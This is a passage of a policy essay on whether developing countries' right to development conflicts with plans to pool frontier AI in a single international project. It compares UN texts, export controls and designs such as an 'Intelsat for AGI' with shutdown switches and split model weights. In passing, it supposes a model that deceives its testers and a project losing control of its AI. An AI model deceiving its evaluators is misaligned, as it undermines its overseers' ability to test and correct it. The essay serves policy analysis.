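| Chinese-led resolution, July 2024 | Access, capacity, a say, perhaps freedom to develop | Indirect, through the 2030 Agenda |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Access, capacity, a say | Cites the right among its principles |
| BRICS declaration, July 2025 | Access, capacity, a say | Cites the right in a passage on human rights |
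| South Centre submission, November 2025 | Access, capacity, freedom to regulate | Bases its argument on the right |
| Group of 77 statement, January 2026 | Capacity, a say | Resemblance only |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Access, some capacity | Resemblance only |

The two resolutions of 2024 are linked to the right to development only weakly and indirectly. Both reaffirm the 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development, which governments adopted in 2015 and described as informed by the 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development. The United States could sponsor a resolution on that basis without accepting that development was a right. In the Global Digital Compact, by contrast, governments said they would use digital technologies to advance all human rights, including the right to development. But the compact's provisions on sharing AI are no firmer than those of the two resolutions,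 so citing the right did not obviously produce a stronger commitment.

The New International Economic Order has almost disappeared from this debate. The Group of 77 did not mention it in January 2026, and neither did the General Assembly in the Chinese-led resolution. The Group still sponsors Assembly resolutions entitled "Towards a New International Economic Order", one of which passed in 2022 by 123 votes to 50. Diplomats may have left the programme out of their texts on AI because rich countries support the 2030 Agenda but not the older programme.

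### The Expert Mechanism's study

The fullest official treatment of AI as a right-to-development issue is a study for the Human Rights Council by the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development (EMRTD). The UN Human Rights Office's *Call for input for EMRTD study* (2025) asked for evidence on AI, cultural rights and the right to development. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI* reports that the mechanism's chair, Klentiana Mahmutaj, wrote the draft, which experts discussed in New York on 22 April 2026.

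Because the study includes cultural rights, much of the evidence concerned languages, traditional knowledge and the use of people's work as training data. The Indian organisation IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice warned in their *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study* that AI could continue a "neo-colonial development project" and reduce cultures' capacity to develop freely. A company could address some of these complaints by paying for data or supporting more languages, without having to share its most capable model.

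The South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) deals more directly with technology. It asks for technology transfer and training without intellectual property barriers or "restrictive end-use conditions" that prevent local adaptation. The South Centre would object, for example, to a licence that lets a Kenyan company use a foreign medical model but not modify it to work in Swahili, much as the Group of 77 objected to restrictive licences at UNCTAD.

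This demand is directly linked to the older campaign. The South Centre takes it from a 2023 paper whose lead author, Carlos Correa, was one of the experts who advised UNCTAD on its failed technology code in 1987 and later became the South Centre's executive director. Correa has carried his concern about licence terms from the code to AI, though governments' statements seldom mention the code.

The South Centre also wants countries to keep "national policy space" to make their own AI rules, but supports a binding worldwide minimum for human rights and corporate accountability. It fears that a few companies from developed countries will dominate the technology. Some of its examples are much simpler than frontier AI, such as small systems that screen for tuberculosis on mobile phones in India, often without broadband. A country could have many such systems and still be unable to build a leading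 model.

### What civil society groups asked for

Just before the Geneva Dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of campaign groups from developing countries, published the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They complained that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development" and that a few American and Chinese companies controlled over 90 per cent of AI data centre capacity. They said poorer countries supplied minerals, energy, water and badly paid labour but had little influence over the results.

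In *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, Lean (2026) reports that the groups wanted to apply to AI the climate-law principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which richer countries take on more of a shared burden. They also proposed a "global facility for public compute", in which a central hub would coordinate research centres in several places and researchers from developing countries could use the centres' computers. The facility would help meet the claim to capacity without requiring any company to reveal how it trains its models.

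Unlike the Group of 77, the campaign groups address the conduct of governments as well as companies. They asked for a moratorium on selling or using systems that seriously threaten human rights, including spyware and some forms of biometric surveillance. A government that bought such systems would not meet this demand by acquiring the technology to make them at home.

### The case for a legal duty

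Some academics argue that rich countries already have an obligation to help close the AI divide, and that this help is not charity. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) bases the obligation on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, combining Article 15, on sharing in scientific progress, with Article 2(1), on international assistance and cooperation.

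One proposal is to judge AI policy by four tests: who benefits, who bears the burdens, who has a say in setting standards, and whether capacity grows. Suppose an American company builds a data centre near Nairobi. Kenya could ask whether its hospitals and universities will get computing time, whether the centre will take electricity from nearby homes, whether Kenyans helped write the technical standards, and whether local engineers will learn to run it. The tests do not directly address a ban on building frontier AI.

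Effoduh and colleagues also explain why chips alone would not create capacity. Africa has about 18 per cent of the world's people but less than 1 per cent of its data centre capacity, and about 600 million Africans lacked electricity in 2022. So their suggestions include building data centres close to renewable power, mixing public and private finance, and giving countries access to computing power in stages.

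The Covenant does not specify how much help each country owes. Because the United States never ratified it, a developing country would have a firmer legal basis for asking China for help than for asking the United States, although the UN texts mostly direct the demand at developed countries.

Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, rely more on the 1986 Declaration. They argue that building AI expresses human creativity and scientific progress, which human rights law protects. Countries that adopt AI early may gain a lasting lead. Shutting others out, for example through trade restrictions, can therefore obstruct human rights. They conclude that both individuals and nations need equal opportunities to take part in developing and using AI, and that nations should be free to choose their own strategies.

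This is the most explicit attempt here to derive something like a freedom to develop from the right to development, but it is cautious. Kriebitz and colleagues acknowledge that the right's legal status is disputed and that neither it nor cultural rights are unconditional. They ask whether some models might become so basic that excluding people from them violates human rights, but warn against creating new rights too readily. A trade restriction may also be justified even if it is an obstacle to rights. For example, a government may protect people by refusing to sell a dictator computers for tracking dissidents.

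### The American position

The United States now opposes giving the UN authority over AI. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the forty members of the new scientific panel, which the General Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2. According to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), President Trump told the Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, by contrast, does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

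American companies do not all share their government's view. Roytburg (2026) pointed out in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were heading to the UN to ask for oversight as Trump was rejecting it. US policy has changed since March 2024, when President Biden's administration led the first UN resolution on AI, but even that resolution made technology transfer depend on the supplier's agreement.

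The Trump administration offers poorer countries partnership and trade instead. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, criticised countries that wanted to control every layer of the AI supply chain. He proposed "innovation sovereignty", which he defined as the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Helberg had a point about cost, because even the United States relies on other countries for parts of the chain, and Kenya would waste a great deal of money trying to reproduce all of it.

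His proposal does not address the risk that a supplier will cut off its customers. In June 2026, two of the most capable American models went offline worldwide for 18 days because of the US government, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). A Kenyan company that had built its service on one of them would have had no say in the decision. It could have kept operating if it had been running an openly released model on its own machines. This risk gives a country a practical reason to want some capacity of its own even when foreign access is cheap.

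### Security and property

Security is one of suppliers' two main reasons for refusing to share more. A model that can help a Kenyan hospital find a treatment may also help someone plan a biological attack or break into a power company. France told the Security Council that AI was making such dual-use expertise easier to obtain. A provider can cut off a customer who misuses an online service, but it cannot take back a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned.

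The property argument is that companies pay for research because they expect to profit from it. If a government could make them give away their training methods, they would have less reason to invest and more reason to hide what they know. States accepted part of this argument in both 2024 resolutions, which protect intellectual property.

Neither argument justifies refusing everything. Renting computing time to a university in Accra does not reveal a company's secrets, though the supplier may need to check how the university uses it. Helping to pay for electricity or an engineering degree creates even less risk. Both arguments are much stronger against handing over the weights of a frontier model, which is one reason the UN texts concentrate on training, finance and infrastructure.

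### Export controls

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, mainly to slow Chinese military progress, and tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule extending the system to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could have bought freely. Most other countries, including India, Brazil and Kenya, would have faced a default limit of roughly 50,000 leading chips each through 2027, with exemptions for small orders. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models.

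Trump's administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. Kenya was far below the limit, so the rule would have made little immediate difference there. India had more to lose because it was planning large data centres. But a foreign government had capped both countries' future computing power without giving them a say. In July 2025 Trump ordered officials to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. This improves access for friendly buyers, but Washington still decides who qualifies.

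China's own export controls complicate its image as a champion of open access to AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covered the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Under such rules a Kenyan could still use a Chinese chatbot, but a Kenyan data centre might need Beijing's permission to run a restricted model on its own machines.

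However, the draft exempts technology already made public through papers or open-source releases, and it promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse, which is also a reason the United States gives for its controls. Less than two years after telling the Security Council that it opposed discriminatory barriers, China was preparing to decide which foreigners could host some of its models.

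### Have governments objected to pooling?

None of the governments' statements described here discusses pooling. The governments were responding to proposals for panels, common standards and independent oversight, all of which would leave companies and states free to build frontier AI. Li's "exclusive game" and Wagner's "mere users" were complaints that a few countries and companies had too much control. An international body might answer those complaints if it gave developing countries real power, but it might reproduce the problem if the same few countries ran it.

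Some of their other demands would be hard to reconcile with pooling. If China means its "equal rights to develop" to include frontier AI, it could not consistently accept a rule against national projects. The Group of 77's wish for "their own AI capabilities" is less clear. Pooling would still allow smaller models for local languages, farming or medicine, so it would conflict with this wish only if the group also wants its members to build frontier systems.

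Rich countries' positions fit pooling even less well. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the General Assembly in September 2026 that every region should develop its own computing power and large language models. The United States, which has the most frontier AI to give up, has come closest of these governments to an outright objection. Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, a phrase broad enough to cover pooling.

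## What plans for a single frontier AI project offer other countries

### Why build frontier AI in one place?

Supporters of pooling mainly want developers to have more time. Suppose a company discovers that its newest model deceives the people testing it. The company might want to stop for six months to find out why, but a rival two months behind, which might be less careful, would overtake it. A single project with no rivals could stop without being overtaken. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) sets out this argument in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* without committing himself to it.

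Time may matter most during an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems do much of the research on their successors and progress becomes extremely fast. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), a plan for a single project, argues that even a pause of a few months could then be hugely valuable. A single project might also find it easier to protect its model weights from theft. And if several governments controlled the project, no single country could use it to dominate the others.

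Pooling would concentrate enormous power in one organisation, which might still lose control of its AI if it were slow or incompetent. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) raises the possibility that the first project to build sufficiently capable AI would become a de facto world government. If that is even slightly likely, a seat on the project's board could be worth far more to Malawi than a cheap AI subscription.

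Several people proposed a single project in 2023. That April the investor Ian Hogarth suggested in the Financial Times that the riskiest research should take place at one highly secure site. In October Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, as the only institution allowed to build advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits fairly and enforce a moratorium on development by everyone else. The three did not try to show that governments would agree to this.

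### An "Intelsat for AGI"

The 2026 plan is much more specific. It would create an organisation modelled on Intelsat, which built the first worldwide satellite communications network. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The plan's author is tentative about the whole idea and expects many details to be wrong, but wanted to give critics something concrete.

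Nine countries would found the organisation, none of them a member of the Group of 77. Five of them, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, have essential roles in the chip supply chain. Taiwan does too, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

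| Who holds equity | Share | How they get it | Do they vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Investment | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Investment | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Free | Unclear |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Purchase, in stages | Countries only |

Votes follow equity, so the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least six founders, so any four founders could block one. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what basic principles it follows, when to release a model and whether to amend the treaty. The founders hold 67 per cent of the votes, just over two-thirds, so the other 184 UN member states together could not block a major decision even if they bought every share on sale.

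The actual balance of votes might be more lopsided. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the free 10 per cent may carry no votes, and companies would not vote either. In that case, if companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or 78 per cent. The only restraint on it would be the need for six founders to agree.

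The organisation would hire one or more companies to build the AI and would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies could otherwise manage. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Each founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. The organisation would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six founders consented. These precautions would protect the smaller founders if the United States tried to take over, but Malawi, which would not be a founder, would have no switch and no part of the key.

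Members would promise not to train any AI model using more than 10²⁷ calculations unless the organisation approved. They would also accept checks to confirm that their own models could not do much of the work of AI research. The organisation could change the limit as training methods improved. Such changes are not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could perhaps lower the limit alone.

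A country that does not join can still be "in good standing" if it respects the training limit and does not attack members. It would get its free equity, cheap but restricted access to the organisation's models and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty, and to give it a fair share of any resources that became newly valuable. However, the draft treaty would allow only members to buy frontier chips, so Malawi could follow every rule and still be unable to equip a university with modern chips unless it also invested.

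Countries that lost their good standing would be shut out of all AI-related trade. This penalty could become very severe because AGI, by definition, can do nearly every kind of work. If most imported medicines and machines depended on AI at some stage, the ban could cover much of a country's trade.

The author admits that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that the United States is likely to dominate AI anyway and that this arrangement may be the only feasible way for other countries to get any real control. A Malawian minister might agree with this prediction and still consider the terms unfair.

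### What India and Malawi would receive

Half of the free 10 per cent would go equally to each country, and half would depend on population. Suppose that all 184 UN members outside the founding group are in good standing and that the founders take none of the free equity. These countries have about 7.5 billion people. A country with *p* people would receive, as a percentage of the whole organisation,

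5 ÷ 184 + 5 × (*p* ÷ 7.5 billion).

| | India | Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.47 billion | 22 million |
| Equal part | 0.027% | 0.027% |
| Population part | 0.98% | 0.015% |
| Total | About 1.0% | About 0.04% |

A country gets a seat on the board of governors if it provides more than 1 per cent of the investment in the project. India's free share is just over 1 per cent but would probably not count, since India would not have invested anything to get it. Even if free shares did count, Malawi would need about 24 times its share to qualify.

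Buying a seat could be very expensive. The author expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If investors put in that amount, a 1 per cent stake would cost $10 billion. India could afford that, but it is roughly Malawi's annual economic output.

Malawi fares better under the plan as a recipient of money. If the organisation distributed $1 trillion in profit in a year, Malawi would receive about $420 million, or $19 per person. India would receive about $10 billion, or $7 per person, because half of the free equity is split equally among countries, which favours small ones. The payment would be substantial for Malawi, but the countries in control could vote to reduce it by amending the treaty.

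### How the original Intelsat treated developing countries

In 1962 the US Congress created COMSAT, a private company, to build a worldwide satellite network with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States was losing the space race and wanted a quick success that would also win influence in developing countries. But American officials left those countries out of the first negotiations, partly because they expected them to demand one vote per country.

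The United States signed the interim agreements in 1964 with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the network, based on its international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. New members could have only 17 per cent between them, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also required 12.5 per cent from other members, so the United States needed some European support, but it did not need the support of any developing country.

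In exchange for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, and it did. The new agreement took effect in 1973. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) gave every country one vote in an Assembly, which considered general policy and amendments. A Board of Governors had separate powers, and its members' votes depended on their countries' investment, which followed their use of the satellites. No member could hold more than 40 per cent of the board's votes.

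Up to five seats on this board went to regional groups of at least five members, however little they had invested, so a country with a 0.05 per cent stake could share a governor with its neighbours. Malawi's free share in the AGI organisation would be almost as large, but the 2026 plan has no similar rule.

Developing countries seem to have got good service from Intelsat. Pelton's essay *INTELSAT*, from the mid-1980s, reports that it had 110 members, served 170 countries and territories and charged every user the same rates. About half of its 1,500 or so routes produced less than 10 per cent of its revenue, and a company interested only in profit might not have served many of them. Intelsat had also introduced a service for places that made few calls and a programme of technical help. Pelton worked there and wrote partly to defend it, so the essay is probably too favourable, but the number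 of countries that joined suggests they found it useful.

Intelsat also allowed its members to build alternatives. The interim agreements had ruled out regional satellite systems, but the permanent agreement created a procedure for approving them, and Arab countries and Indonesia later had their own. A country that disliked Intelsat's prices or decisions could help build another system. Under the AGI plan, a country that tried to build an alternative at the frontier would lose its good standing.

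By the 1990s fibre-optic cables and other satellites were taking Intelsat's customers in rich countries. Intelsat had to cut its prices there, and because it could not charge poor countries more, their prices fell too. With the Cold War over, the United States had less interest in using satellites to win influence, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. An intergovernmental body, now called ITSO, remained to oversee the company's public service duties. If the company goes bankrupt or misuses certain "Common Heritage" radio frequencies, governments may license those frequencies only to operators that sign a public services agreement (ITSO 2018). Poor countries therefore kept some protection after rich members lost interest in owning the network together.

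The AGI plan would also begin with interim terms, which the members would replace within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. The Intelsat negotiators expected other countries to catch up with American satellite technology, which would give those countries a stronger position in the later talks. Forethought acknowledges that with AGI the American lead might grow instead, and the United States might then refuse to give up influence. Brazil had a similar worry about joining the Baruch Plan on the promise of better terms later.

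### Resources, access and proceeds

Dennis and colleagues distinguish three things that a leading AI country could share: the resources for building AI, such as chips, data, skilled people and training methods; access to finished systems; and the money made from those systems. In the AGI plan, countries in good standing receive access and money but very few of the resources for building AI.

This is an understandable choice for anyone worried about a race. In some models of AI competition, sharing technology can encourage a country that is behind to start racing, because it has a better chance of winning. A believable promise of money or useful products can have the opposite effect, since the country gains something by staying out. But Dennis and colleagues point out that countries without advanced AI may struggle to shape or regulate systems that foreigners built. Money does little to solve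 this problem unless the country can spend it on chips and training.

They also warn that powerful countries could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones into policies against their own interests. Countries that control oil or the financial system already use that control to extract concessions. Suppose Malawi's hospitals, banks and tax office all rely on the pooled organisation's models. The founders then accuse Malawi of helping a neighbour train an illegal model, which Malawi denies. The founders have enough votes to decide that Malawi is no longer in good standing, and the draft treaty has no court that could overrule them. Intelsat's members could take a major decision to arbitration, although Pelton reports that none ever had.

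The risk exists even without pooling, because an American or Chinese supplier can already cut off a foreign customer. But Malawi can now look for another supplier. If all the suppliers merged, Malawi would depend much more on the treaty's safeguards. Dennis and colleagues think arrangements meant to promote self-determination will probably need ways to hold the provider to its promises.

### A company open to investors

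Bostrom would rely on share ownership instead of a new treaty organisation. One or more AI companies would sell shares to people and governments around the world, under rules set by the companies' home country. In one version, anyone could buy ordinary shares in a single American company, but shares with ten or a thousand times as many votes might go only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. A foreign government might be able to buy up to 20 per cent.

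This would resemble pooling only if governments also suppressed the company's competitors, which Bostrom presents as an option. Even then, a private company would be in charge, and the American government could stop it from selling its best products abroad. The United States would also normally collect most of the tax on its profits.

Bostrom concedes that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but asks what the realistic alternative is. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything, to compare his proposal with a national American project. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, compared with 0.96 for a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else. Open investment would therefore be somewhat more equal than an American project, though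 still extremely unequal.

Bostrom's company compares less favourably with the "Intelsat for AGI". Malawi would get a small stake in the Intelsat project without paying, whereas in Bostrom's company it would have to find the money or hope that a charity or a UN fund bought shares for it. India would have more to gain from open investment, because its government and wealthier citizens could buy larger stakes.

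### A project led by the UN

A UN-led project might give every country a vote. Forethought describes it as more legitimate than a US-led coalition and more likely to include China, which would reduce the danger of a race. But Forethought also expects it to be less feasible, involve more concessions to authoritarian governments and risk deadlock in the Security Council. Bostrom doubts that the countries and companies now in the lead would agree to it or pay for it. He also asks how it would keep secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries.

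These are mostly doubts about whether a UN project would happen and whether it would work. Neither writer claims that it would be less fair to developing countries, but feasibility matters to those countries too. The Enterprise, the seabed authority's mining company, had the support of most governments but never mined anything. Similarly, a UN laboratory without leading engineers or chips could give Malawi an equal vote but have nothing to share with it.

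### Designs that pool less

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a joint project between the United States, its allies and AI companies, alongside an inspection agency and an agreement on chips. The joint project would start with a pilot and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This could suit Malawi better than the Forethought plan, because Malawi could qualify for chips by regulating AI properly, without buying a share in the project. The agency would also promote research and benefit sharing, much as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear technology.

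In *AI 2040*, Larsen, Dean and colleagues propose almost the opposite. They want the world to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In their scenario, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. This would do much more to meet the claim to capacity than a secret joint laboratory would, at least for countries that could get chips and electricity.

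Countries could also pool less of AI development. One note in Forethought's series argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. The note says it is unclear whether this is technically possible. If it is, Malawi might be free to build quite advanced systems for farming or medicine.

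### What governments and companies have proposed

No government appears to have proposed pooling by early December 2026. The United States would have to agree to any realistic version, which looks unlikely after President Trump rejected international control in September (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). His administration has instead made an accord with six American developers. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that officials may let the industry set up its own organisation for safety and security standards. Foreign governments would have no obvious role in it. The Forethought plan might appeal to the US government more than a UN project would, because it leaves the United States in charge of most decisions, but it would still require American companies to stop competing at the frontier.

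The administration does cooperate with other countries on science. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) describes an initiative that Argentina, Chile and Indonesia have joined to widen researchers' access to advanced computing. This might help a scientist in Jakarta run a large experiment, which would meet a small part of the claim to capacity. It would not give Indonesia a share in frontier AI or a vote on how companies develop it.

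Other governments have concentrated on common rules. In September, twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to broker a global agreement on AI. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, wants governments to go further by licensing AI companies and halting work on systems that improve themselves, but he would not merge the companies.

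OpenAI has come somewhat closer to the reasoning behind pooling. On 30 November its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. They argued that shared rules would stop careful companies from falling behind, which is also one of the main arguments for a single project. However, Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Their proposal also gave no role to countries without frontier AI.

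### How the designs compare

The scores below are for a country like Malawi, which would follow the rules but could not afford a large investment. Intelsat is included for comparison, although it dealt with a much less powerful technology.

| Design | Access | Capacity | Freedom to develop | A say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat after 1973 | High: equal rates for all users | Medium: some technical help | Medium: a procedure for separate systems | Medium: an Assembly vote and perhaps a shared board seat |
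| MAGIC, 2023 | Medium: benefits for members | Left open | Low: narrow AI only | Left open |
| Forethought | Medium: restricted use and 0.04% of equity | Low: no frontier chips without membership | Low: only below the training limit | Very low: no board seat |
| Bostrom, single company | Low to medium: depends on the host and on buying shares | Low | Low, if governments ban rivals | Very low |
| Belfield | Medium: a mandate to share benefits | Medium: chips for countries that comply | Low, once the partnership absorbs other projects | Low: the United States and its allies lead |
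| UN-led project | High, if it works | Medium to high, if members share research | Low, with a ban on rivals | High, with equal votes |

All the plans that would ban rivals score low on freedom to develop, because a single project relies on the ban for time to stop. They differ much more in what they offer a country in return. The Forethought plan scores low on both capacity and giving countries a say, but its main aim of keeping the United States on board does not require all of these low scores. The plan could add regional seats like Intelsat's, and let countries in good standing buy chips for work below the training limit, without ending the American majority. An equal vote on the release of models would be a much larger concession, because it would give developing countries a share in the decisions that the founders most want to control.

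## Does the right to development count against pooling frontier AI?

No government has made a full case against pooling on these grounds, but one could assemble it from the texts of the past fifty years. A foreign minister might argue as follows:

1. Every people has a right to development, and the right extends to technology.
2. The right covers building frontier AI, not only using it.
3. Pooling forbids a people to build frontier AI.
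4. Forbidding what a right covers is wrong without a sufficient justification.
5. Pooling has no sufficient justification, and its benefits do not make up for the loss.

If all five statements are true, pooling is wrong, so a supporter of pooling has to reject at least one of them.

### Is there a right to technology at all?

A lawyer for the pooled body would first argue that the right has weak legal standing. The 1986 Declaration is a resolution that does not mention technology, and the Charter's article on science mainly lists what states "should" do. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Use of Scientific and Technological Progress* (1975) is a little firmer, because under its fifth paragraph all states "shall co-operate" in building up developing countries' scientific and technological capacity. But it is also a resolution, and a government could claim to have cooperated by paying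 for a few scholarships. The UN Human Rights Council put the Expert Mechanism's study of AI and the right to development on its programme for September 2026, which gives the subject official attention but creates no duty.

However, a government negotiating a new treaty is helping to decide what the law should be, so it can say that the treaty would be unfair to its people even if no court applying existing law would agree. The 146 votes for the 1986 Declaration are some evidence that most governments shared its idea of fairness.

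The right's weak legal standing matters more if the negotiations fail. If other states created the pooled body over Malawi's objections, Malawi would need to rely on a binding treaty, such as the African Charter or the Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights. Neither would help against the United States, which is not a party to either.

### Using AI and building it

The older texts give the minister some support for a right to build. The 1986 Declaration entitles people to "contribute to" development as well as enjoy it, and someone who only subscribes to a foreign model contributes little to making it. In the 1974 Charter, the UN General Assembly called for the creation of "indigenous technology" and recognised each state's right to choose its means of development. Kriebitz and colleagues point to a similar idea in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which allows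 those peoples to set their own priorities and strategies for development. A people that may choose its own strategy might choose to build AI rather than rent it.

But a right to choose one's means of development cannot cover every means. Kenya may choose to manufacture refrigerators, but under the Montreal Protocol it may not fill them with chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The Charter also calls for indigenous technology in forms suited to developing countries' economies and needs. A medical model that works well in Swahili fits this description better than a training run costing billions of dollars. The texts therefore support building AI in general much more clearly than building frontier AI.

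Most countries could not build frontier AI even if they were allowed to. Forethought's draft treaty would require permission for training runs above 10²⁷ calculations. If a leading chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, it performs about 1.3 × 10²² in a year, so a run at the limit would need roughly 80,000 chips working all year. Effoduh and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole of Africa has about 150 data centres, compared with more than 2,500 in the United States. A ban on runs above this limit would not stop Malawi from doing anything it can do now.

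A freedom can still be valuable to a country that cannot use it yet. Malawi might join a regional project in fifteen years, or use the possibility of joining to bargain for a better price from a foreign supplier. Training can also become cheaper. Effoduh and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported training a competitive model for about $6 million in 2024, although this figure covered only the final training run, not the research behind it.

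As training methods improve, a run far below 10²⁷ calculations may produce a dangerous model, and the organisation would then have reason to lower the limit. The rule might eventually affect Malawian universities, even if it affected only a few companies when Malawi accepted it.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026), a critique of safety rules based on computing power, says poorer countries experience such rules as "enforced technological underdevelopment". It argues that computing thresholds keep local innovators out and leave them dependent on services from rich countries. Forethought's limit would not do this at its starting level, because local innovators do not train models that large. The complaint fits the plan's rule on chip sales to non-members much better.

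The minister's claim that the right to development covers building frontier AI is therefore plausible for a country like India, which has many engineers and plans large data centres, but for Malawi it is mostly about what the country might build in the future.

### Countries that sign the treaty

A government that signs a pooling treaty chooses to give up its freedom to build frontier AI, so it would be odd for it to complain that the other members had forbidden it to build. States routinely give up freedoms by treaty. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, have agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

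A pooling treaty would not bind countries that refuse to sign it. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without that state's consent. The rule follows from the legal equality of states. If nine governments could ban AI development in Malawi by signing a treaty among themselves, they would be legislating for Malawi. A later convention extended the rule to treaties made by international organisations, so the pooled body could not get round it by signing its own agreement with the United States. A commentary on that convention, *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), describes the requirement of consent as a fundamental principle of international law.

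Governments could still extend the ban to outsiders in two ways. The ban might become customary law, though this would probably take years. The UN Security Council could act much faster, because every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, although Iran claimed a treaty right to enrich. If the United States, China and the other permanent members wanted to stop AI development outside the pooled body, they could try to use the same power. Malawi's only consent to such an order would be its decision to join the UN in 1964.

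Signing a pooling treaty does not fully settle the question, because the Declaration calls the right to development inalienable. A government could reasonably limit how its people exercise the right for ten years, but a promise that bound later generations would be much harder to defend. Under the Vienna Convention, a state usually cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

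Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how countries might leave or relax such an agreement, using the example of one between NATO members and China to limit the computing power used to train AI. Finke suggests letting a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If an outsider began building one, members would have time to respond before it was ready.

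India would find it harder to leave a pooled project than a shared limit, which would let it keep its own laboratories and engineers. Under pooling, it would have closed any frontier laboratory it had, and its best engineers might work for the international body. A legal right to leave would be worth much less unless the treaty also let India take some staff and knowledge with it.

### Pressure on countries that stay out

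If Malawi stayed outside the treaty, no rule in the Forethought plan would forbid it to train a large model. But if it trained one without permission, it would lose its good standing and all AI-related trade. Finke also expects members of an agreement to press other states to sign, because the risks from AI would fall on everyone. This pressure could be nearly as effective as a ban.

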